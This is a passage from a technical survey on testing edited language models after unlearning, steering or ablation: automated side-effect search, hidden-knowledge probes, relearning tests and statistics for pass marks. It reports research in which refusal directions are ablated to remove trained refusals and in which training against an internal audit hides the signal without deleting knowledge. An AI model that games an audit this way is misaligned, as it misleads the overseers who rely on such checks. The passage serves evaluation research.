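| Zephyr-7B | 7.90 | 8.49 | 10.3 | 30,300 | 2.13 billion |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.6 | 16.5 | 38.6 | 25.7 | 2,870 |

The model with a perplexity of 2.13 billion had to meet the same minimum scores as the others, although a perplexity that high suggests a model that can't write at all. Gradient ascent can push the probability of some tokens almost to zero, and a modest number of them in a large body of web text can dominate the average. Perplexity was therefore a poor guide even to whether a model could still hold a conversation.

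These studies all measured abilities the researchers had chosen in advance. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports each test separately so that a failure in one area isn't hidden in an average, but a lost ability will still go undetected if no test covers it.

### Searching for side effects that nobody specified

A different approach is to compare the two models' answers and have a program work out how they differ. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a pipeline that does this in four steps:

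1. Sort a large set of prompts into groups on similar subjects, and have the original and edited models answer the same prompts in free text.
2. Show a language model 20 answers from each model for one group. It writes a hypothesis in plain words about how they differ, such as "the second model gives vaguer answers".
3. Test the hypothesis on prompts that played no part in writing it. A second language model, called the discriminator, reads the hypothesis and a single answer, without knowing which model wrote it. It then gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
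4. Keep only the hypotheses that pass a statistical test, corrected for the number of hypotheses tried.

The third step is the most important. A language model asked to find a difference will nearly always suggest one, even between two identical models. But a false hypothesis shouldn't help the discriminator work out which model wrote new answers. Pope and colleagues measure the discriminator's success by the AUC, which is the chance that a random answer from the original model gets a higher score than a random answer from the edited one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

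The correction in the fourth step is necessary because some useless hypotheses will pass by luck. Among 50 of them, about two or three would reach the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$. The pipeline uses the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which puts the p-values in order from smallest to largest and finds the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M}\,q$$

where $M$ is the number of hypotheses and $q = 0.05$. It accepts the hypotheses with the $i$ smallest p-values. To accept ten out of 50, for example, the tenth-smallest p-value must be at most 0.01. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted hypotheses to about 5%.

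To check the pipeline, the researchers gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a narcissist or a supporter of gun rights. The pipeline identified the persona in every run, even when the prompts were about other subjects. But the differences were large, with an average AUC of 0.94, so the check doesn't show how well the method detects subtle damage.

A more realistic test used a model with ten factual edits to its weights. The model's probability of agreement on standard yes-or-no questions about personality and values changed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. But in free text, the pipeline found that the edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. It described entertainers as exiles or political prisoners. One edit had changed a person's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and its effects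 had apparently spread to unrelated people.

### What unlearning Harry Potter did to other answers

Pope and colleagues also examined a Llama-2-7B model trained to unlearn the Harry Potter books. The method, from *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023) by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, trains the model to continue text about the books as though it had never read them. The edited model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and said his best friends were "a talking cat and a dragon".

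The pipeline compared the original and edited models on three sets of prompts, and Pope and colleagues repeated the comparison three times:

| Prompt set | What the models had to do | Hypotheses tested | Average number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Say whether they would make a statement about values or personality | 135 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA | Answer questions that invite common misconceptions | 15 | 0.7 |
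| BOLD | Finish the opening words of a sentence from Wikipedia | 50 | 10 |

On BOLD, the original model tended to give names, dates and other details, though some were wrong. The unlearned model more often left a blank, asked the user to fill in the missing words, or made a general remark. It also gave people and things the wrong roles and invented stories, including one about the actor Gregory Peck in a chicken costume. None of the accepted hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter.

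The effect was mild. The highest AUC was 0.644, so even with the best hypothesis, the discriminator would rank a random pair of answers correctly only about 64% of the time. A user who saw a few answers from the unlearned model, with nothing to compare them to, would be unlikely to notice the effect.

BOLD probably revealed the damage because its prompts require specific facts about named people and institutions. Pope and colleagues suggest that unlearning Harry Potter, also a named entity, made the model less confident about such facts in general. The Persona prompts mainly elicit opinions, which a model can give without recalling specific facts. The training method may also have contributed, because it rewards plausible substitutes for the truth. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that training a model on false replacement answers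 made it hallucinate more on unrelated tasks.

The result for TruthfulQA is harder to interpret. The original model already makes many mistakes on these questions, and the hypotheses sometimes described different kinds of mistake without making clear which model was more reliable. The discriminator could then tell the models apart but swap their labels. The statistical test accepts only an AUC above 0.5, so it discarded these hypotheses even though the models may have differed.

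The edited model could have changed on Persona despite the zero discoveries there. With 135 hypotheses and 400 judgements for each, a single real difference needed an AUC of roughly 0.60 to pass. On the statements about utilitarianism, the edited model's measured tendency to agree fell by about 9 percentage points, but the matching hypothesis had an AUC of only 0.543 and failed the test.

The number of accepted hypotheses also depended on the discriminator. The Qwen model used in the main experiments accepted ten across all three prompt sets, while two smaller models from Google and OpenAI accepted only one and two. The BOLD result may still be true, since the Qwen model could only have succeeded on unseen answers if they differed in some way. But a weak discriminator can miss damage of this size, so finding no damage is weak evidence of safety.

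### What the pipeline cannot find

The pipeline examines typical replies of up to 112 tokens to a single prompt. It can therefore miss rare failures, problems that appear only later in a conversation, and errors in long reasoning. It also compares only the models' outputs, so it can't show whether the unlearned model still stores the plot of Harry Potter.

An accepted hypothesis isn't necessarily true in every detail. Most combine several claims, and the discriminator may succeed because of only one of them. The pipeline also has no answer key for checking facts. In one accepted hypothesis, the unlearned model's listed errors include calling DiNardo a cardinal instead of an archbishop, but this is presumably Daniel DiNardo, the former archbishop of Galveston-Houston, who is also a cardinal. The unlearned model plausibly makes more factual errors, but confirming this would take questions with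 known answers.

The same weakness would limit the pipeline on the Perl models, because even with programming prompts, the discriminator would read the programs without running them. It would easily detect the empty replies from the all-layer edits, but it might accept the recognizable Perl from the single-layer edit, as a human reader might.

Pope and colleagues present their method as a way to decide what to test next, and it is cheap enough for that, at about 9 cents per hypothesis in language model fees. It is easier to guess where damage will occur than what form it will take. Su and colleagues found, across two models and three unlearning methods, that perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on related passages and least on distant topics. They also trained a simple program to predict the spread of damage before unlearning, mainly from how similar the forget set is to the text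 being tested. For gradient ascent on Llama, the best version explained about 70% of the variation on a subject absent from its training data. However, the program predicts perplexity, which gives little indication of how many answers will be wrong.

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) searches directly for wrong answers. It builds harmless questions around key words from the harmful texts in the forget set, then uses reinforcement learning to generate more questions that expose losses. According to Su and colleagues, the search found damage that standard benchmarks such as MMLU had missed. Because it concentrates on failures, it doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter them, but it can find gaps that a random sample of prompts would probably miss.

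## Capability that remains behind wrong answers and refusals

Searching for wrong answers can show what an edited model has lost, but not whether it still has an ability that it no longer shows. Tests for this residual capability require different levels of access. Some only change the form of a question, which anyone who can chat with the model can do. Others require the probabilities of possible answers, or the model's weights, so that researchers can read its internal activations or briefly retrain it.

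### Recognising an answer without stating it

Even an unedited model can recognise a fact that it fails to state. To state the fact, it usually has to give the right answer a higher probability than any other answer, but to recognise it, the model only has to rank the right answer above a few alternatives, or "Yes" above "No".

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. Further training on unrelated facts then damaged their ability to state the invented facts much more than their ability to confirm them. When the researchers instead trained the models on a new answer, the models stated the new answer but confirmed both the old and the new. So ordinary further training can leave a model able to recognise a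 fact it no longer states, and an unlearning method that teaches replacement answers might do the same.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six unedited models definitions and asked for the matching words. They counted a word as a failure only if all 21 attempts were wrong. Among the English failures with a clear result on a four-option test, the models recognised about 11 words for each one they didn't. One model answered "isolationism" 21 times when the right word was "unilateralism", but got it right in all 20 attempts when given the first letter. Across the English words, giving the correct first letter raised the success rate by 50 percentage points compared with trying again.

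Models can also recognize a correct answer by inference. When Xia and colleagues replaced the correct option with a plausible wrong one, models chose the replacement 28–41% of the time. They chose the original 48–61 percentage points more often. A multiple-choice score therefore reflects both stored knowledge and what the model can work out from the question, so a test of an unlearned model needs a similar control.

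### Refusals that hid geography facts

Proud and Fram's geography experiment used two copies of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to refuse certain questions and to name a plausible wrong place if someone removed the refusals. As noted earlier, these models refused all 159 direct questions, such as one about the capital of Canada.

The researchers then had a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, propose candidate answers such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa. They asked the edited models about each candidate separately and selected the one with the highest odds of "Yes" over "No". When the true answer was among the candidates, this method selected it 90.8% of the time on average for the edited models, compared with 96.2% for the intact model. The edited models had kept most of their ability to recognise these facts after the refusal training.

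However, this procedure would not have helped an outsider. Across all 159 facts, including those whose true answer was missing from the list, it found the right answer 83.7% of the time. The small model's majority answer was right 85.2% of the time, so an outsider could have done slightly better by ignoring the edited models. Proud and Fram also note that they had examined some of the facts while planning the experiment. A more demanding test would use facts that the small model doesn't know.

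Candidate lists cause a related problem when researchers don't know what the model has learned. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) builds its lists from the model's sampled answers, and the model nearly always recognises at least one of them. This makes a concealed answer hard to distinguish from one the model never learned, so the paper measures how strongly the model recognises its best candidate.

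The RMU experiments show how much the scoring method matters. In the eight runs that edited the deepest layer, Proud and Fram first ranked candidates by how probable the model found them as completions. Accuracy was only 0.47–0.60. When they ranked candidates by the probability of "Yes", the models chose the true answer for every fact tested. A developer who used only the first score would have concluded that the models had forgotten around half of the facts. (As noted earlier, all 24 RMU runs also exceeded the limits on collateral damage.)

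Proud and Fram found a similar gap with invented facts about film directors. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about the directors and added a defence meant to make the refusals harder to remove. Five of twelve models passed the initial checks. Ablating directions linked to refusal cut the refusal rate of these five from at least 98.6% to at most 3.1%. After ablation, they stated the right director on 0–46% of questions, compared with 57–61% for models without the defence, but they still ranked the right director first among four candidates on 94–99%.

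The gap between stating and recognising answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tested the two on different questions and selected only ablations that kept recognition at 90% or higher. They also aimed the ablations at refusals rather than recall, so damage from the ablations may partly explain the poor stated answers.

### What answer probabilities add

A model that refuses, or replies in the wrong format, might still give the correct option the highest probability. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) checked this for eight unlearning methods. On multiple-choice biosecurity questions, it compared how often a model wrote the correct letter with how often the correct letter was the most probable of the four. The two accuracies were closely correlated, so refusals and bad formatting seldom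 hid correct answers.

RMU was a partial exception. Only 40% of its answers were in the required format, but about 40% of those were correct, compared with roughly 30% overall. Jang and colleagues gave every badly formatted answer a score of 25%, the rate expected from guessing, which lowered the overall figure. The difference may also mean that RMU disrupted formatting most on the questions where it had removed the most knowledge. With ELM, the method designed for fluent erasure, 90% of answers were correctly formatted and accuracy was still about 30%.

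These results are compatible with the geography experiments. Jang and colleagues took two measurements from the same multiple-choice question, whereas Proud and Fram asked a different question about each candidate. So reading probabilities may add little when the question format stays the same, even if a new format reveals a lot.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that the answer format can change which unlearning method looks better. They measured how little extra text a model needed to give the right answer. When the model only had to prefer the correct letter to the other three, RMU and NPO both looked slightly better than no unlearning. When the correct answer had to beat every other token in the vocabulary, both looked much better. When the model had to write the answer out, RMU still reduced success on two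 of the three subjects, but NPO tended to increase it.

### Decoding the hidden states

In September 2026, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues argued in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that output tests can miss knowledge however carefully researchers ask the questions. Their theorem concerns the last step of the model, where the output layer gives each token a score and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If the only two tokens score 3 and 1, the first gets 88% of the probability, and adding 5 to both scores leaves that figure unchanged.

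Suppose the position of the hidden state along some direction $v$ reveals the answer, but moving along $v$ raises every token's score equally. The answer is then present in the hidden state without affecting what the model writes. If the scores respond almost equally, with deviations of at most $\varepsilon$, the theorem limits what reaches the output:

$$I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

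The left side is the information that the next token $Z$ gives about the answer $S$ beyond what the preceding text $C$ gives. On the right, $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for each answer. If $\varepsilon = 0$, the next token adds no information about $S$, however much the hidden state contains.

The theorem shows that hidden knowledge is possible, not that any unlearning method produces it. Its two results also aren't strictly comparable. The result for the hidden state doesn't assume that the observer knows the preceding text, so some of the information it counts may only identify the question.

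To look for hidden knowledge in practice, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a decoder for each layer. They started from a copy of the unlearned model's output layer and trained it to predict forget-set answers from that layer's hidden states. They used 80% of the forget-set questions for training and the other 20% for testing, and found more of the forgotten material in the hidden states than in the output on all three benchmarks:

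- On TOFU, almost every unlearning method leaked more through the decoders than through the model's answers.
- On MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles, several methods reproduced almost none of the articles' wording in their output, but the decoders recovered a significant amount. One question asked when Paul O'Grady hosted a party for Elton John. The NPO model answered 2004, and a decoder at a late layer gave the correct year, 2005.
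- On the biosecurity questions from the WMDP benchmark, models edited with NPO and two other methods leaked almost nothing in their written answers, but decoders recovered substantial content. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the methods compared, at 31.2%, but was more vulnerable to the decoder than NPO.

These decoders may have learned some of the answers in training instead of reading them from the model. Testing on separate questions prevents a decoder from memorising the test answers, but it could still have learned related facts from the training questions. The decoder for the smallest model in the study has about 260 million weights, and the TOFU forget set has 20 questions about each author. If the split was random, the decoder trained on about 16 questions per author and could have used what it learned to answer the other four.

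Running the same procedure on a retain-only model would be a useful control, because any success there would have to come from the decoder's training or from guessable answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no such control. Their news results are more convincing than their TOFU results, since a decoder can hardly learn the wording of an article it hasn't seen. They still need a control, because unrelated news stories share many common words.

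The results for RMU are ambiguous in the same way. Jang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the unlearned model's hidden states and recovered nothing meaningful. The larger decoders may have read information that the classifiers missed, or they may have learned more during training.

### How relearning tests work

A relearning test fine-tunes an unlearned model briefly on some of the forgotten material, then tests it on the rest. If the model recovers the rest faster than a model never trained on any of the material could learn it, some of the knowledge probably survived. The quick return of Perl after 8 examples is evidence of this kind.

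Relearning results need to be compared with those of a model that never knew the facts. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) measures how easily a short prefix of an answer makes a model produce the rest. Answers stayed hard to extract from a model trained only on the retain set throughout relearning, but became much easier to extract from RMU models trained in the usual way. Both had the same fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't fully explain the rebound.

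A model's accuracy before relearning also affects how to interpret its gain. A model whose accuracy rises from 30% to 50% gains more than one that rises from 45% to 55%, but ends with lower accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore also compares models with nearly the same accuracy before relearning.

A failure to recover a capability doesn't prove that the edit deleted it, because the edit may have damaged the model's ability to learn. Proud and Fram checked this for PISCES, a method that edits selected internal features. The edited models could still learn: they learned 5 of 8 newly invented facts, compared with 6 of 8 for the original. But editing randomly chosen features also made several models resist relearning, so the resistance may not have come from finding the right features. In another experiment, Proud and Fram skipped the relearning test because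 their procedure couldn't undo even an ordinary RMU edit and would have made any method look robust.

Numerical precision can also change the result. Developers usually store weights as 32-bit numbers during training but often publish them in 16 bits, and the rounding can erase small changes. In Proud and Fram's gentlest Perl relearning runs, 82% of the measured recovery disappeared when they evaluated the model in 16 bits. After stronger fine-tuning, almost all of the recovery remained in 16 bits. In some other runs, the 32-bit originals showed 2.3 to 7.2 times as much apparent forgetting as the 16-bit copies.

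### When the test teaches the answer

Feng and colleagues argue that some tests add the knowledge they are meant to uncover. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy also improved on questions held out from the fine-tuning. The model had never known these authors, so the gain couldn't be recovered knowledge.

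They attribute the gain to accidental patterns in the dataset. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) likewise reports that a model trained only on the retain set often answered TOFU forget-set questions correctly, including some that seem hard to guess. A correct answer on TOFU therefore doesn't always mean that unlearning failed, and the baseline accuracy on forget-set questions is above zero.

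Reisizadeh and colleagues' relearning results show another sign of this problem. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on a small part of the forget set, then measured how much of the forget set it could reproduce. The TOFU score measures how often the model's answer implies the true one, and the news score measures how much its output overlaps with the original wording. On both, a higher score means more leakage.

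| Model | TOFU, before relearning | TOFU, after | News wording, before relearning | News wording, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 26.7 | – | 56.3 | – |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 22.4 | 31.9 | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 22.4 | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 20.4 | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 20.4 | 0.9 | 26.8 |

Three of the scores after relearning are higher than the original model's. Relearning can't restore more than the model had, so at least some of the increase must be new learning. The amount of recovery is therefore hard to interpret without a retain-only control, although new learning doesn't explain every rebound.

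Proud and Fram measured the effect directly in a tiny model. They reset the embeddings of words connected with certain facts, and recall fell to 6%. Transplanting the embeddings from another model restored recall to 82%. But the same kind of transplant raised recall from 3% to 60% in a model trained without those entities, so the donor model had supplied much of the knowledge.

Prompts can also carry information. Feng and colleagues examined an earlier test that placed an automatically optimised string of 100 tokens before each question. They calculated that the string could hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 needed to encode the answers the model got right. This shows only that those answers could have fit in the string. The optimisation used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct access to most of the answers.

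In a stronger follow-up experiment, they trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions and then optimised a string on that copy. Adding the string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried answers from the copy or helped the original model use knowledge it already had.

The argument that fine-tuning re-teaches lost knowledge is least convincing when very little training restores most of the lost accuracy. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on just five examples raised an RMU model's accuracy on biosecurity questions from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, but they could teach the model to choose an answer letter again. When Feng and colleagues scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, fine-tuning restored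 less of the accuracy, particularly after NPO.

Dang and colleagues found that a small number of examples related to the forget set fully restored the forgotten knowledge, but unrelated examples did not. If relearning only repaired the answer format, unrelated examples might have worked too. The related examples could have reactivated old knowledge or taught something new, but full recovery from so few suggests that much of the old knowledge had survived.

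### Forecasting recovery from internal traces

Relearning tests take time, so a quick measurement that predicted their results would be useful. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) tested one on 398 published models that had unlearned part of TOFU.

Their audit, J-Access, asks questions that point to a forgotten author without giving the name. It examines only cases where the model doesn't give the name either. A technique called the Jacobian lens estimates how activations in the middle of the model would affect its later layers, and uses that estimate to turn them into a ranked list of tokens. If part of the author's name appears in the top ten, the audit counts the author as accessible. The final score is

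$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{retain-only}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{retain-only}}}$$

where each $A$ is the share of questions on which the author is accessible. If the shares are 45% for the unlearned model, 10% for the retain-only model and 60% for the original, the score is 0.7.

The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models had more access than the retain-only model. Medians varied widely by method. The median was 1.00 for models fine-tuned to say "I don't know", meaning the audit found as much access as before unlearning, and 0.00 for NPO, the same as for a retain-only model.

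Song and colleagues then fine-tuned selected models on some forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave the retain-only model the same training and subtracted its gains. Models with higher audit scores recovered more (a correlation of 0.35). The correlation was 0.45 within individual methods, and 0.71 when the audit also looked for words from the answers. Models with higher scores also recovered in fewer steps (a correlation of −0.70), perhaps partly because a model that has forgotten less starts closer to the recovery threshold.

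The forecast was weakest among models that had passed a minimum standard for forgetting, where developers would most want it. Its correlation with recovery in those models was only 0.18. The audit also couldn't reliably predict which facts would return. Given one fact that returned and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 50–56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning often disables a shared route to the facts, and that relearning a few of them reopens it for the rest.

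They also tried training models to get a low audit score. The table compares the results with those for other unlearned models, which they classed as deep or shallow deletions using a separate test that copies activations between models.

| Model | Audit score | Recovery rate after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for a high audit score | 0.67 | 28% |
| Strong penalty for a high audit score | 0.55 | 39% |
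| Gradient ascent with retain-set training, shallow deletion | 0.62 | 80% |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training, deep deletion | 0.09 | 2.5% |
| RMU, shallow deletion | 0.59 | 70% |
| RMU, deep deletion | 0.05 | 0% |

The penalty lowered the audit score but increased recovery, so training with it hid the signal without deleting the knowledge. The deep deletions are evidence against the claim that unlearning always fails. The model trained with gradient ascent and the retain set kept about as much general utility as any in the comparison, so damage is unlikely to explain its low recovery rate. Song and colleagues give no utility score for RMU, so damage remains a possible explanation for that method's result.

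Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, PARS, also trains a model against an internal test, but it keeps retraining the decoders as the model changes, which should make it harder for knowledge to go undetected. The results in the earlier table are mixed. On news articles, PARS reduced how much wording returned after relearning. On TOFU, it leaked less than NPO at first, but both reached 20.4 after relearning.

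### Forgetting a text or forgetting a subject

Even a test designed to detect hidden knowledge can miss it if every question comes from the forget set. Jia, Li and colleagues argued in *The Erasure Illusion* (December 2025) that a model can appear to forget a novel but still do well on fan fiction based on it.

To test this more widely, they generated new sentences related to each forget set. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the forget set and kept the fluent sentences that became more probable and whose internal representations were far from those of the forget set. They then applied seven measures of forgetting to 18 unlearned models, which covered three base models, three forget sets and two methods.

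In 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%), the average scores for the forget set and the related sentences differed by more than half a standard deviation. In 68 of those 77, the related sentences looked less forgotten than the forget set. These differences were most common with a fantasy novel (38 of 42 comparisons), followed by biosecurity texts (22 of 42) and toxic comments (17 of 42).

Jia and colleagues designed the sentences to expose failures, so 61.1% isn't an estimate for ordinary related text. Most of the measures also depend on the probability the model assigns to a sentence, and a fluent sentence can be probable for reasons unrelated to the forgotten material. Applying the same measures to a retain-only model would show how much of the gap reflects knowledge that unlearning should have removed.

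Whether a model should forget the related sentences depends on whether the goal is to remove a document's influence or a whole subject. If the goal is to remove one novel's influence, the model may still know its characters from reviews and fan fiction. But if the goal is to remove dangerous knowledge, a test limited to the forget set covers only part of what the model must forget.

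## How to test an edited model for lost and remaining capability

A developer who has decided what a model should lose and what it should keep still needs tests with pass marks. Proud and Fram write their two conditions for success, a limit on damage and a limit on what remains of the target, as follows:

$$\Delta U_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\theta_0) \le \epsilon, \qquad \max_{a \in A(B),\, f \in F} M_f\big(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\big) \le \tau$$

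- $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the model's weights before and after the edit.
- $\Delta U_{\text{retain}}$ is the loss on retained abilities, and $\epsilon$ is the largest loss the developer will accept.
- $M_f$ is the score on the target when the questions have format $f$, and $F$ is the set of formats.
- $a$ is an attempt to recover the target, such as a short fine-tuning run, and $A(B)$ is the set of attempts an attacker could afford with budget $B$. It should include doing nothing.
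- $\text{cast}$ converts the weights to the numerical format in which people will run the model.
- $\tau$ is the highest target score the developer will accept.

Because the test takes the maximum across formats and attacks, the model fails if any one of them brings the knowledge back. Nobody can try every attack, so passing means only that the attacks tried didn't work. For steering, and for ablation that doesn't aim to remove knowledge, only the damage condition applies, together with a measure of the intended effect.

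There are no natural values for $\epsilon$ and $\tau$. Proud and Fram allowed a 10-point drop in Python and Bash, which a programmer might find hard to accept. Developers should set the limits before they see the results, but they rarely do. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible.

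### Tasks with checkable answers

Every capability score should depend on whether the answer is right, which means running the program for code, comparing the final number with the known answer for maths, and using a verified answer key for facts.

The rule used to extract a model's final answer also affects its score. Singh changed only this rule on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and one model's accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs. An edit that only stops a model from marking its final answer could therefore look like a loss of arithmetic ability. It's safer to score each answer with both a strict rule and a lenient one, and to count missing answers separately.

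Tests of retained abilities should cover some that are close to the target and some that are far from it. If a model has unlearned Perl, for example, tests of Python and Bash are close and a test of history is far. Su and colleagues found the most damage near the forget set, but some even on distant topics, so both kinds of test are needed.

Tests that require long answers reveal many losses that short-answer tests miss. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing one layer could sharply reduce scores in maths and coding, while summarization stayed largely stable. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) pruned half the weights of Qwen3-8B and gave it the same questions in several formats. Of the accuracy it could lose in each format, the model lost 21% when it had to write the answer and 5% when it only had to rank four options.

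After pruning, the model could still produce most of the right answers, but they were less often its first choice. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always picked its most likely token. But the share of questions with at least one correct answer among ten random samples barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%.

Retained abilities are probably best tested in the hardest format and the capability meant to be removed in the easiest, because a user needs the model to write a working solution the first time, while an attacker can ask ten times or supply a list of options. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) scores forgetting by the worst result across several forms of a question, and every method it compared looked worse than under an existing benchmark.

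### Varying the strength and choosing comparisons

Researchers should test each method at several strengths, because a weaker setting might achieve the same result with less harm. They should compare methods at settings that change the target equally. For unlearning, the number of training steps is one measure of strength. Researchers should save the model often during training, because a collapse like the one in Perl can happen within six steps.

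*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) shows how to choose a steering strength and what can still go wrong. Raj steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. In each case, Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three multiple-choice tests within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Even the pessimistic end of the confidence interval had to be within the limit. Raj then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions.

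With the 3-point budget, 11 of 55 settings no longer passed. A strength that looks safe on the questions used to choose it can fail on others, so some questions should be kept for a final test. The same budget also didn't prevent losses in written-out maths, where accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average. Raj used only 64 problems, and just 14 of the 56 individual results showed a clear drop, so the average is better evidence than any single result.

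The edited model then needs something to stand next to:

- **The unedited model** should answer the same questions with the same prompts and settings. Running it twice also shows how much scores vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such a null test, which compares two samples from the same model.
- **Random interventions of equal size** show how much harm comes from disturbing the model at all. For steering, this means random vectors of the same length, and for ablation, the same number of randomly chosen heads or weights.
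- **A retain-only model** shows what a model could answer without ever having seen the forget set.

A single random vector is not enough as a control, because it can change the result on its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested. Raj used 20 random vectors of equal length for each setting, 20 vectors built from shuffled labels, and 20 that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. On average, none of the three sets changed the target behaviour noticeably, while the real vectors did. Raj applied these controls to the intended effect, but they would be just as useful for side effects. If random vectors lower the maths score as much as the real one does, the damage probably has little to do with what the real vector represents.

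Retain-only models are practical to train when the model is small or the facts are artificial. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes teaching a model two sets of invented facts, then repeating the training from the same starting point with the same data minus the forget set. For larger models, *Position* (2026) recommends that researchers use the closest available substitute and state what it is.

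The retain-only model also helps define collateral damage. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) points out that, in image classifiers, retraining without the forget set changes some nearby answers too. Collateral damage therefore includes only losses that retraining would have avoided.

### An invented example

The results below are invented. A developer has made a model unlearn a dangerous subject and run five tests, each with 1,000 questions, before and after the edit.

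| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency (0 to 2) | 1.95 | 1.93 |
| MMLU, answered with one letter | 68% | 67% |
| Maths, with written working | 80% | 66% |
| Direct questions about the target | 90% | 5% |
| The same target questions with four options | 95% | 88% |

The edit would seem to have worked very well if we tested only fluency, MMLU and the direct questions. The model writes as before, has kept its general knowledge and almost never answers questions about the dangerous subject.

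The 14-point loss in maths shows collateral damage, and it is far over the limit if the developer had set $\epsilon$ at 5 points. A user who needs the calculations is worse off whatever kind of loss this is. The next step is to identify the kind by counting unfinished or unmarked answers and checking whether random edits of the same size do similar harm.

The four-option score reveals residual capability. A model that knew nothing would get about 25% by guessing, so it helps to rescale the score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 100:

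$$\frac{88 - 25}{100 - 25} \times 100 = 84$$

The rescaled score before the edit was 93. If the model either recognises an answer or guesses at random, it still recognises about nine tenths of the answers it recognised before. A developer who had set $\tau$ at 10 on this scale would have to reject the edit, even though the model scored only 5% on direct questions.

The model could have earned part of its 88% score by working out answers from the options. Testing a retain-only model would show how much. If that model scored 50%, the gap between 50% and 88% would still be strong evidence that the knowledge had survived.

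Averaging the scores would hide much of this loss. With fluency converted to a percentage, the mean of fluency, MMLU and maths falls only from 81.8 to 76.5, so a 14-point loss looks like a 5-point one. Fluency belongs in the report because users care about it, but it should be reported separately so that a high fluency score can't offset wrong answers.

### How many questions are enough

Small tests can make harmless edits look damaging and damaging ones look harmless. For answers that are either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary with a different sample of questions:

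$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ is the number of questions. With 171 questions and 65% accuracy, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35 / 171} = 0.036$, or about 3.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 58% to 72%. The Auto Steer study had 171 questions for each behaviour, so its accuracies of 32.2% for humour and 33.3% for emotion don't show which did more harm.

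Comparing the two models question by question is much more precise, because both tend to find the same questions hard. Let $b$ be the share of questions that go from right to wrong after the edit, and $c$ the share that go from wrong to right. The standard error of the change in accuracy is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{change}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

If 10% of 1,000 answers change correctness, half in each direction, the standard error of the paired accuracy difference is $\sqrt{0.10/1000} = 0.01$, or 1 point. With two separate samples of 1,000 questions at 65% accuracy, it would be 2.1 points, and reducing that to 1 point would take about 4.5 times as many questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general, since it needs only a different calculation.

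In the invented example, the 1-point drop on MMLU is therefore about as large as its standard error and could easily be chance. For maths, suppose 17% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3% went from wrong to right. The standard error is then 1.3 points, so the 14-point loss is far too large to be chance.

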